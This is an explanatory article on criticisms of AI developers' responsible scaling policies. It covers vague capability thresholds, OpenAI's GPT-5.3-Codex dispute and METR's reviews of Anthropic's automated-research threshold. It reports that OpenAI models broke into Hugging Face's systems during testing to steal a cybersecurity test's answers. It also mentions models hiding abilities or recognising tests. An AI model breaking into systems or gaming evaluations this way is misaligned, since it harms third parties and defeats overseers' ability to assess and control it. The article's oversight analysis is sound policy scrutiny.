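# Criticisms of Responsible Scaling Policies in AI

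## What scaling policies are and what critics say is wrong with them

A responsible scaling policy is a document in which an AI developer names the model abilities it considers dangerous and describes the protections it intends to have ready when a model reaches them. "Scaling" means making models more capable by training them with more computing power. The policies deal with catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of harms as severe as mass death or the destabilisation of global systems. Companies handle other harms, such as disinformation and offensive output, under other rules. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are also scaling policies.

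### How a policy works

A scaling policy is a conditional promise. Anthropic (2026), explaining why it had rewritten its own policy, described the original commitments as "if-then" commitments, meaning that if a model exceeded a certain level of ability, the company would introduce stricter safeguards. This form suits developers because they have to write rules for dangers that have not arrived yet. In September 2023 language models were little more than chat interfaces, and two and a half years later they could use computers and carry out long chains of actions by themselves. A conditional policy lets a developer plan for such changes, so the policy doesn't soon become useless, without wasting effort on restricting a 2023 chatbot as if it could design a pathogen.

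A developer starts by describing an AI ability that worries it, and this description is called a capability threshold. For example, one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, covers AI systems that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results.

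The developer also has to find out whether a model has crossed the threshold, which is hard because nobody can run the real experiment. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But a model can pass a knowledge test without being able to walk a novice through building a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, especially since stronger models had come out by the time such studies ended.

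The developer applies the safeguards when a model crosses the threshold, or comes so close that the developer cannot rule out that it has. For biological weapons, Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that scan users' prompts and the model's answers and block dangerous material. It exempts some trusted users from them, pays outsiders to find jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions), and guards the model weights against theft. A thief who copied the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, could run the model elsewhere without the company's filters. Anthropic activated these safeguards in May 2025.

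The last step in a scaling policy is for the developer to hold back if the safeguards are not ready. Without some version of this step, the policy commits the developer to testing its models but not to acting on the results. GovAI, a research centre, recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that version 1.0 committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was still described as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures that keep risk acceptable. Anthropic gave up the unconditional form of that promise in February 2026.

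Anthropic called its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, but the term has changed meaning more than once, which can confuse readers of older criticism. In version 1.0, ASLs classified models as well as safeguards. Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time, was an ASL-2 model, for which the company had to take fairly modest measures, such as publishing a model card and enforcing a usage policy. ASL-3 required hardened security and limits on access to training techniques. Anthropic deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it better understood what such models would be like. In October 2024, it narrowed the term to safeguards alone, and since February 2026 it has used the term only for protections it already maintains. For future models, Anthropic now describes the argument a developer should be able to make about the risk, because it decided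 that fixed lists of controls were too rigid.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The Decoder explained in *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* that a High system needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

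In the summer of 2026 OpenAI had to apply the upper level for the first time. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. Two weeks later it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*, which said that with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Meanwhile, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning (a trial-and-error stage of training) and put its largest run on hold. OpenAI also required a form of monitoring for its most capable training runs that adds roughly 20% to the computation.

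Constantin also reported that another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI had not been running the monitoring on that model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Every safeguard in a scaling policy depends on a prior estimate of a model's abilities, so if the estimate is too low, the safeguard is not triggered.

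Anthropic has held back as well. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Version 3.4 of its policy allows the company to do this even when the policy doesn't require it.

### Where the policies came from

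The idea of a responsible scaling policy came from ARC Evals, a non-profit, now called METR, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. *Scaling AI Safely*, a 2024 policy report from the Federation of American Scientists, describes how the idea spread. ARC Evals helped Anthropic write version 1.0 of its policy, released in September 2023, and a few days later published a post on the motivation for such policies and their basic structure. DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Inflection AI published documents on "responsible capability scaling" around the time of the British government's AI Safety Summit that November. In December, OpenAI released a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, which had a similar design but used new vocabulary.

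Anthropic hoped that its policy would make its own teams treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and that rivals would copy it. It also hoped that a crossed threshold would serve as evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act together. In 2026, Anthropic judged that the policy had pushed it to build better classifiers and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. The hope of using thresholds as evidence mostly failed. Anthropic often could not tell whether a model had crossed one, which left it with a weak case to make to others.

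Anthropic has revised its policy eight times, five of them in 2026.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version, with ASLs and the commitment to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | "ASL" now means safeguards only; new threshold for AI research; longer interval between full assessments |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; two AI research thresholds in place of one |
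| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite; Roadmap and Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold; explicit freedom to pause at any time |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More power over outside review for the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New wording for the threshold on novel weapons |
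| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | AI research threshold revised again; fewer staff see fully unredacted Risk Reports |

Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its policy as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December. Version 2 of OpenAI's policy dates from 15 April 2025. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the document because it no longer suited the systems the company was building (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

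### Anthropic's current policy

Version 3.4 opens with a table of four capability thresholds: help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, AI systems with enough access and independence to commit serious sabotage, and the automation of research, especially AI research. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do and, in a separate column, what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it does not promise to do alone. Next comes the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public, nonbinding goals on which Anthropic grades its own progress. One goal was to develop an in-house method for finding jailbreaks that would match all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the completion date as 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The policy then sets rules for Risk Reports and governance. A Responsible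 Scaling Officer oversees the policy, staff can report breaches anonymously, and an outside party checks roughly once a year whether the company followed its own procedures. The board approves changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from the shareholders. An appendix adds commitments that depend on what competitors do.

A Risk Report is Anthropic's public assessment, due every three to six months, of the danger from its models as of a given date. It covers every publicly released model and some that only staff use. For each threat, the company explains how the harm could happen, what its tests found, which protections are in place and how much risk remains. It then gives an overall assessment and must explain why the benefits justify the risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report. The board and the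 Trust must approve it too if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to a danger other developers already pose (marginal risk).

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows this in practice. The section on misaligned models, those that pursue aims their developers did not intend, makes its argument in eight numbered claims, one of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also lists ways the argument could fail. For example, models may recognise tests as tests more often than Anthropic believes. Anthropic must commission a full outside review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and its redactions keep readers from judging the conclusions. METR did examine one part of the August report, with access to a private version. In its *Review of the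 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

### Two early verdicts

The two texts that framed the criticism appeared before any of this reporting existed. The first, *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023), came out on 25 October 2023, five weeks after Anthropic's version 1.0. Simeon Campos, who wrote it as simeon_c, had been working for about ten months on AI standards in European and international bodies. He argued that AI developers had ignored what other dangerous industries already knew. A nuclear plant operator has to show that the chance of disaster is below an accepted level, and whatever the operator does not understand counts against it. Under a scaling policy, as Campos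 read it, the developer tests for certain warning signs and continues if none appear, without ever arguing that a model that passes is safe.

Campos made the point by comparing ARC Evals's outline with ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management. ARC Evals had asked developers which observations would make it unsafe to continue, what protections they needed, how they would catch early warnings, whether they were prepared to pause, and how outsiders could check on them. Campos found ISO 31000 more demanding. Under it, an organisation first decides how much risk, and of what type, it will accept, which gives its protections a target to meet.

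Campos expected the framework to be "negative by default", and much of the harm he had in mind was indirect. A developer could make weak commitments and take credit for the strong ones that the framework might in theory hold. The label "responsible" would reassure people who ought to be worried. But he liked the principle that a company must meet stated safety requirements or stop, and he thought capability tests were useful for monitoring. He wanted developers to rename the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and to state at the top that nobody could show them to be sufficient and that governments should not turn them into public policy.

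The Federation of American Scientists examined Anthropic's version 1.0 and OpenAI's beta framework in a report for NIST, the US standards agency. It found the policies "underspecified, insufficiently conservative" and poor at handling structural risks, which come from the combined effect of many developers' systems. It compared these risks to climate change, which results from many companies' combined emissions. It drew up criteria for a good policy and concluded that no existing policy met most of them. Yet it called the policies net-positive and wanted them encouraged. It reasoned that the commitments were burdensome and therefore a sign that the developers were serious. OpenAI had committed to testing versions of its models tuned to bring out dangerous abilities, and Anthropic had committed to pausing whenever its safety work fell behind. Anthropic's commitment is now much weaker evidence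 of seriousness because it is no longer unconditional.

The two texts reach opposite verdicts but agree on a surprising amount. Both object to vague thresholds, want developers to state how much risk they accept, and hold that voluntary policies cannot replace public ones. The federation also shared some of Campos's dislike of the name "responsible scaling", which assumes that scaling will continue. They disagree mostly about what to compare the policies with. The federation compared them with the status quo, in which developers had made few commitments, so a demanding one looked like progress. Campos compared them with risk management in other hazardous industries and feared they would crowd out such practices in AI. The federation saw that danger too, and warned that developers who seem careful could make regulation look less urgent, but it gave the danger less weight. California, New York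 and the European Union have since introduced rules for frontier developers, which is evidence against the fear that lawmakers would see less need to act. But those rules draw on the voluntary policies, and Campos had wanted developers to warn governments not to draw on them.

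## Loosely defined thresholds

Campos and the Federation of American Scientists disagreed about whether scaling policies do more good than harm, but both called the thresholds underspecified. A threshold can be underspecified in several ways, which need different fixes. The developer may use a word that reasonable people interpret differently, or leave out an important number. It may also describe the threshold clearly even though nobody has a test to show whether a model has crossed it.

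### Vague words, missing numbers and missing tests

The Federation of American Scientists objected that reasonable people were likely to differ about phrases that Anthropic and OpenAI used to define their thresholds. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy called for ASL-3 protections if access to a model would "substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse". OpenAI's 2023 framework rated a model High if it gave "meaningfully improved assistance" that let anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, create a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear threat. If a model saved a would-be poisoner three weeks of reading, one evaluator might call that a meaningful improvement and another might reply that the poisoner would have succeeded without it, and the framework's wording allows both readings.

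Anthropic measured the increase relative to the risk in a world without language models. A relative measure treats a tenfold rise in a one-in-a-billion danger the same as a tenfold rise in a one-in-a-thousand danger. *Responsible Scaling*, in which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) compared Anthropic's policy with British government guidance, recommended that companies state the absolute amount of added risk instead. IAPS also wanted separate thresholds for biological and cyber misuse, so that a developer could not combine them into one general judgement about misuse.

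Campos focused on the lack of numerical probabilities. Anthropic had written that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to be able to persist on its own in the real world, and unlikely to overcome even simple security measures meant to stop it from stealing its own weights. Campos pointed out that "unlikely" could mean one in ten, one in a hundred or one in a thousand. He doubted that Anthropic's staff could demonstrate a chance below one in a thousand, and he found the higher figures alarming. Leaving out the number also protects the developer after an accident, because nobody can tell whether the company managed the risk badly or had terrible luck. If the company had forecast a chance of one in a thousand, people would rightly suspect the forecaster.

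A threshold can include a quantity and still be loosely defined. ARC Evals gave the example of a threshold at which a model could guide most people with a life sciences degree through developing a bioweapon about as effectively as specialists with PhDs could without AI. Campos asked why the cut-off should be "most", and whether it would be acceptable if only a tenth of those graduates could do it. The answer depends on how much risk the developer accepts, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had stated.

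Clearer wording can't make a threshold usable if there is no test for the capability it describes. OpenAI, for example, defines "long-range autonomy" clearly enough, as a model's ability to operate independently over extended periods. But it has acknowledged that it has no definitive way to assess this ability and relies on substitute tests, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. Anthropic had the same problem with its biology tests. Adding numbers doesn't solve this either. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes several, but the company reported in July 2026 that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

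### Who decides what the words mean

Critics worry about loose wording mainly because of who gets to interpret it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Safeguards cost a developer time and money.
2. The developer decides what its own thresholds mean.
3. The thresholds allow more than one honest reading.
4. So the developer will tend to pick the reading that asks less of it.

The cost of safeguards varies. Anthropic said it had put its ASL-3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost, but warned that this might not hold at higher levels. By August 2026, OpenAI was reporting that tighter security in its research systems had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". So developers' incentive to interpret thresholds in their own favor probably grows as models become more dangerous.

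Anthropic and OpenAI interpret and apply their own policies by design. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", and the officer and the chief executive make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leadership, which decides.

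The conclusion also assumes that saving money matters more to the developer than its other motives. The Federation of American Scientists wrote that developers could have an incentive to exploit the ambiguity if they did not follow the spirit of the policy, which is to keep dangerous models behind adequate protections. If the wording is loose enough, a company can choose to comply with it while defeating that purpose.

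Companies sometimes choose the stricter option when in doubt. When Anthropic could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. In February 2026, OpenAI treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level. Either company could have waited for proof if it had wanted the least demanding interpretation it could defend.

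### How OpenAI read its own wording

The launch of GPT-5.3-Codex also gave critics their best example of a developer interpreting its policy in its own favour. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that a High cybersecurity rating obliged OpenAI to add safeguards against misalignment, such as the model deceiving its developers or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have done so. OpenAI replied that its framework required them only if high cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it believed the model lacked. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report released with the model.

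Nolan reported that Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, responded that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project, Nolan also reported, argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped the world's benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company could not prove that the new one lacked the ability. It added that if the rules really were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. That last point is hard to answer, because a company that explains an ambiguous rule in the same document that announces its new product already knows which explanation would let it launch. The dispute also had legal stakes, since a California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

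Neither side could settle the dispute, which began with an ambiguous phrase. Even if everyone had accepted OpenAI's reading, they would still have had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy, and OpenAI had only proxy tests and its own experts' judgement to assess that.

The Hugging Face break-in in July raised the same problem at the next level, Critical. The unreleased model and GPT-5.6 Sol, a newly released model that OpenAI had rated High, broke in to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. According to *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026), several safety experts said the models appeared to have reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had pledged to halt further development until it had worked out adequate safeguards.

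OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) "of all severity levels" in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new attack strategy against hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought that the models were Critical on a plain reading, but saw that the phrase "of all severity levels" left OpenAI room to argue otherwise. The phrase might require evidence that the models can also find the most serious kind of flaw, which gives an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system.

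That argument works only against the first route, because the phrase about severity doesn't apply to the second. On the second, a critic could say that the models had worked for days without help and invented their own way into another company. OpenAI might have replied that Hugging Face was not a hardened target, and "hardened" is also open to interpretation. But OpenAI made neither argument. According to Nolan, it did not answer specific questions about whether the models met the Critical standard, and said it was conducting a thorough review.

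About two weeks later, OpenAI interpreted the same definition strictly. After a few days of tests on Astra, a model that had no part in the break-in, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. Two days after confirming the rating, it released the model with what its *Safety overview* (2026) described as significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

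So the prediction that developers will read ambiguity in their own favour is too strong as a general rule. OpenAI was cautious about the rating of GPT-5.3-Codex, lenient about the safeguards that the rating called for, silent in July and cautious again in August, though the August decision came when the whole industry was watching. The known cases are also a biased sample, because outsiders hear about a doubtful case when a company announces a precaution or a watchdog spots a lapse. They may hear nothing if a developer quietly decides that a model falls short of a threshold.

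### The LeCun test

Cautious decisions by careful staff are mostly evidence of the staff's judgment rather than the policy's quality. The LeCun test is a thought experiment for assessing a policy without relying on such staff. It is named after Yann LeCun, a computer scientist well known for dismissing fears of AI catastrophe. A developer imagines that a rival adopts its policy word for word, as a binding rule, and puts someone in charge who thinks such fears are mostly nonsense. If the policy is well written, outsiders should still expect the rival to behave safely, or at least expect any failure to be highly visible, so that they can hold the rival to account.

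Anthropic's first ASL-3 threshold would do little to constrain a sceptic in charge of applying it. Someone who sincerely believes that chatbots do not "substantially" increase anyone's ability to commit mass murder would honestly judge model after model to be below the threshold. If the policy had instead required stronger safeguards for any model that completed half the tasks on a published list, the sceptic would have to apply the safeguards or visibly break the rule, even if they thought the list was silly.

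It is reasonable to judge a policy by how it would fare under someone who rejects its purpose, even though few rules would pass that test. Anthropic hoped that rivals would copy its policy, and some of them may not share its worries. A company's leaders and views can also change. A policy that works only while the right people run it gives the public little reason for more confidence than they already had in those people.

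A harder objection is that nobody knows how to write a policy that leaves a sceptic no discretion without making it extremely conservative. The developer would need tests that catch every dangerous model, and with today's methods, tests that sensitive would also flag many harmless ones. The alternative is to let someone else judge. Criminal law relies on courts because legislators don't expect every citizen to interpret the code in good faith. Anthropic accepts much of this in version 3.0 of its policy. It acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and says that third parties with authority over all the leading developers should ultimately decide which safety arguments are adequate.

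### From fixed tests to written arguments

Anthropic's own rules have become less precise since version 1.0 of its policy. The Federation of American Scientists called that version's tests for autonomous abilities "impressively detailed", with clearly defined tasks, but found its procedures for misuse much less well defined. Version 1.0 also specified how much computing power to spend on drawing out a model's full abilities (1%) and required a sixfold buffer between the models tested and the danger point.

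In October 2024, version 2.0 removed most of this. It required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold, rather than run tests chosen in advance. Anthropic explained in the policy's change log that tests fixed in advance might miss new risks or be stricter than the real danger warranted, and that the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

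This rule was stricter in one respect. Anthropic now had to argue why a model that passed its tests was safe, which Campos had complained the policies never did. The procedure for detecting danger became less precise, but the threshold for weapons of mass destruction became clearer. Evaluators were to compare what attackers could do with full access to the model against what they could do with the online resources of 2023, assuming the attackers had funding and up to a year but no specialist knowledge. That is far better defined than a "substantial" increase in risk, although the help still had to be "significant".

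Version 3.0 extended the approach to safeguards, replacing fixed lists of controls with arguments. For known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using its products or stealing its model weights. A manager assessing such an argument must still judge how large an increase in likelihood is significant and how good the argument must be to count as strong.

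OpenAI has made a similar change. Since its 2025 revision, it has described its protections in Safeguards Reports, which its advisory group reviews alongside reports on what the model can do. The group then advises on whether the model is "safe enough to deploy".

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, says the new version is clearly better organised but "isn't much of a commitment", because it generally does not state how much assurance the safeguards must provide. The post also calls the High threshold for cybersecurity vague, and notes that it depends on a model "automating" attacks, when a model might make human attackers far more dangerous well before that.

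OpenAI has improved some of its wording. In 2023, its Critical threshold for cybersecurity required exploits "across all software projects", which no attacker could have demonstrated. The current version requires them in "many" hardened systems. A model can now reach the threshold, but "many" leaves room for argument about the number required.

Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, had an unusually concrete threshold for autonomy. A model crossed it if it could acquire resources by itself and use them to run and sustain extra copies of itself on rented hardware, which an evaluator can at least imagine observing. But DeepMind had not yet tied its thresholds to particular levels of protection, and promised only to produce a plan once a model triggered an early warning.

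These differences make it hard to hold one company to another's standard. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds many shared parts but describes each policy as a distinct approach to managing risk. Definitions can differ even within one company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with the law, warns that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

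### Whether the looseness is excusable

Developers' main defence is that the science is young. The Federation of American Scientists partly agreed, since researchers had little empirical basis for estimating the likelihood of an AI catastrophe. This is a good reason for a missing test and a fair one for some missing numbers, but a poor one for vague wording. OpenAI could define "of all severity levels" without a breakthrough in the science of evaluation.

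Anthropic's revised threshold for novel weapons shows that developers can define thresholds more precisely. The February 2026 version referred to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Since May, the threshold has depended on whether a model can replace scarce human experts, and footnotes explain the terms. They describe a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, experts who number perhaps in the hundreds worldwide, and a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Outsiders still can't test whether a model meets this threshold, but they can now tell which facts would be relevant.

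Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, offered a different defence in the comments under Campos's post. He agreed that the existing policies were insufficient, but thought that writing them into law would make it easier to pass better rules later. Campos had asked for evidence that weak first versions become more ambitious within a few years. Three years on, the evidence is mixed. Anthropic now describes several dangers more precisely than it did in 2023, but commits to less about how it will test for them.

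The claim that fixed tests become outdated has better support. Models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so a rule based on those tests would trigger safeguards without showing that the danger was present. Anthropic also found that full assessments every three months pushed its teams to keep running tests when they could have been improving them. In 2024, it decided that the autonomous abilities it had described in detail in version 1.0 did not call for ASL-3 at the levels it had first considered, and it turned that threshold into a checkpoint for further investigation.

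Critics can instead take that last change as evidence for precise rules, because anyone could see that Anthropic had relaxed the old one and ask why. Outsiders could not see an unannounced change in what the company's staff consider a "strong argument". An outdated test can trigger too early, which costs the developer money, or, worse, miss a new danger, which could kill people. A developer could guard against missed dangers by adding a written argument while keeping its fixed tests.

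The last defence of loose thresholds is that precise rules encourage box-ticking. The Federation of American Scientists worried that developers would work through an outdated list instead of using their judgement. That does happen in heavily regulated industries. But loose wording didn't prevent it at OpenAI, where a dispute about whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed more protection became a dispute about the words "in conjunction with".

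### Whether anyone can check a written argument

If a developer publishes a fixed test, the pass mark and the result, anyone can check whether it followed its rule. But they can't see whether the test measured the right thing, or whether the developer tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities. A written argument is better on these points, because the developer has to explain why its evidence supports its conclusion, and a knowledgeable reader can look for the weak step. For an expert with access to the underlying evidence, a written argument is probably more informative than a fixed test.

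A loosely defined threshold is harder for people outside the company to use. A model can plainly fail a test, but an argument is only more or less persuasive, and the company that wrote it decides whether it is persuasive enough. Outside review helps, and Anthropic's terms for a full review are fairly generous, since the reviewer sees a nearly unredacted report and can publish disagreements with its main claims. But the policy requires such a review only in limited circumstances, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision. When METR examined part of the August 2026 Risk Report and thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold, it could explain its disagreement publicly but could not make Anthropic act on it.

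## The 2026 dispute over Anthropic's automated-research threshold

METR thought Anthropic might have crossed the early warning threshold for AI systems that speed up research, especially research on AI itself. Anthropic worries that such systems could make AI improve so fast that all the other dangers in its policy arrive in quick succession. This threshold comes closer than most to what critics of vague wording had asked for, since it contains a number that people can try to measure. Anthropic treats it as crossed if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. During 2026, Anthropic and METR both tried to work out whether that had happened, and their main estimates were so close to a doubling that the answer depended on how one read the rest of the definition.

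### How the definition changed

Version 2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to judge whether a model could fully replace one of its entry-level researchers. In a March 2025 note quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering, Anthropic distinguished this from a more serious level, the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling means the combined growth in computing power and in how efficiently software uses it. In version 3.0, Anthropic's yardstick was the ability to compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one.

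Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out two ways to meet the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably have to do with automation. For this, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also at double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

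Versions 3.0 and 3.4 both use a factor of two, but they apply it to different baselines. Version 3.0 doubles the actual rate of progress between 2018 and 2024, though people can disagree about how to measure it. Version 3.4 doubles the rate at which Anthropic would be improving its models today if its researchers had no AI to help them. That rate cannot be observed, so Anthropic has to estimate it, and a lower estimate makes the threshold easier to cross.

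### Why doubling progress is harder than doubling output

Anthropic notes in the policy that doubling the rate of progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity. In its example, the computing power behind a new model and the efficiency of the algorithms each triple in a normal year, which gives a 3 × 3 = 9-fold increase in effective scale. Two normal years would bring a 9 × 9 = 81-fold increase, so a company that achieves this in one year has doubled its rate of progress.

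AI assistants can't do much to increase the supply of chips in the short run. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient (3 × 3 × 3), which normally takes three years. So in this example, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra gave a similar figure, roughly 2.5 to 3, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in its investigation of Anthropic.

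She then allowed for the fact that researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as time to think of them. In the simple model she used, the two inputs matter equally:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much labour. Cotra gave a range of four to nine times because she was uncertain how large the speed-up would be and how much of it would come from AI. Researchers also find the easiest ideas first, so sustaining a faster pace takes more and more labour, and she thought the figure might be about ten times after several months. This is more like giving each researcher ten working days in every calendar day than hiring ten times the staff, since a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done as one person.

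Cotra acknowledged that the tenfold figure is rough. If labour counted for two-thirds of the result instead of half, tripling the rate of discovery would take only about five times as much labour. Under any similar assumptions, though, a company's researchers could become twice as productive while the company remained well short of the threshold. Asking staff how useful they find the model, which is close to what Anthropic did first, is therefore a risky way to check whether the threshold has been met.

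### A survey of sixteen people

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Its main reason was that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for its models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

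METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which came out in May, found many faults with the survey. On the most important question, whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months given modest improvements to its tools, the lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 40%. The survey's opening lines told employees that Anthropic would use it to rule the next safety level in or out, and the table with the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

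Five of the sixteen participants first gave an answer that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted them for clarification and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. However, Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR expected the company to correct its report. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it had read only summaries of the conversations. METR also noted that the company had followed up only with people whose answers looked worrying.

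METR's most important objection was that Anthropic's argument revealed little about acceleration, because Anthropic had in effect checked the threshold from version 2 of its policy. AI systems might write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research. Progress could then become enormously faster even though the models had not fully automated anyone's job.

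METR concluded that, on Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. So Anthropic was right about the risk, but its February report gave readers no good reason to believe it.

### Less than two, or roughly two

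METR had recommended that Anthropic report leading indicators, such as algorithmic efficiency over time, which can reveal a change of pace before finished models do. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic wrote in its August Risk Report that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2". The company was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, but believed its models had become a key reason the faster pace continued.

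METR also read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less sure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

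Anthropic's public statement, "less than a factor of 2", was true, since 1.97 is less than two. But nobody can measure the pace of AI progress to within a few hundredths, and a reader could easily have imagined 1.3. METR reasonably suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

In November, METR thought it plausible, but did not claim it was probable, that the models of 15 July had crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

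### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published that review together with a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined the actual pace of research at the company, regardless of what Anthropic had written about it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's methods. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how they performed.

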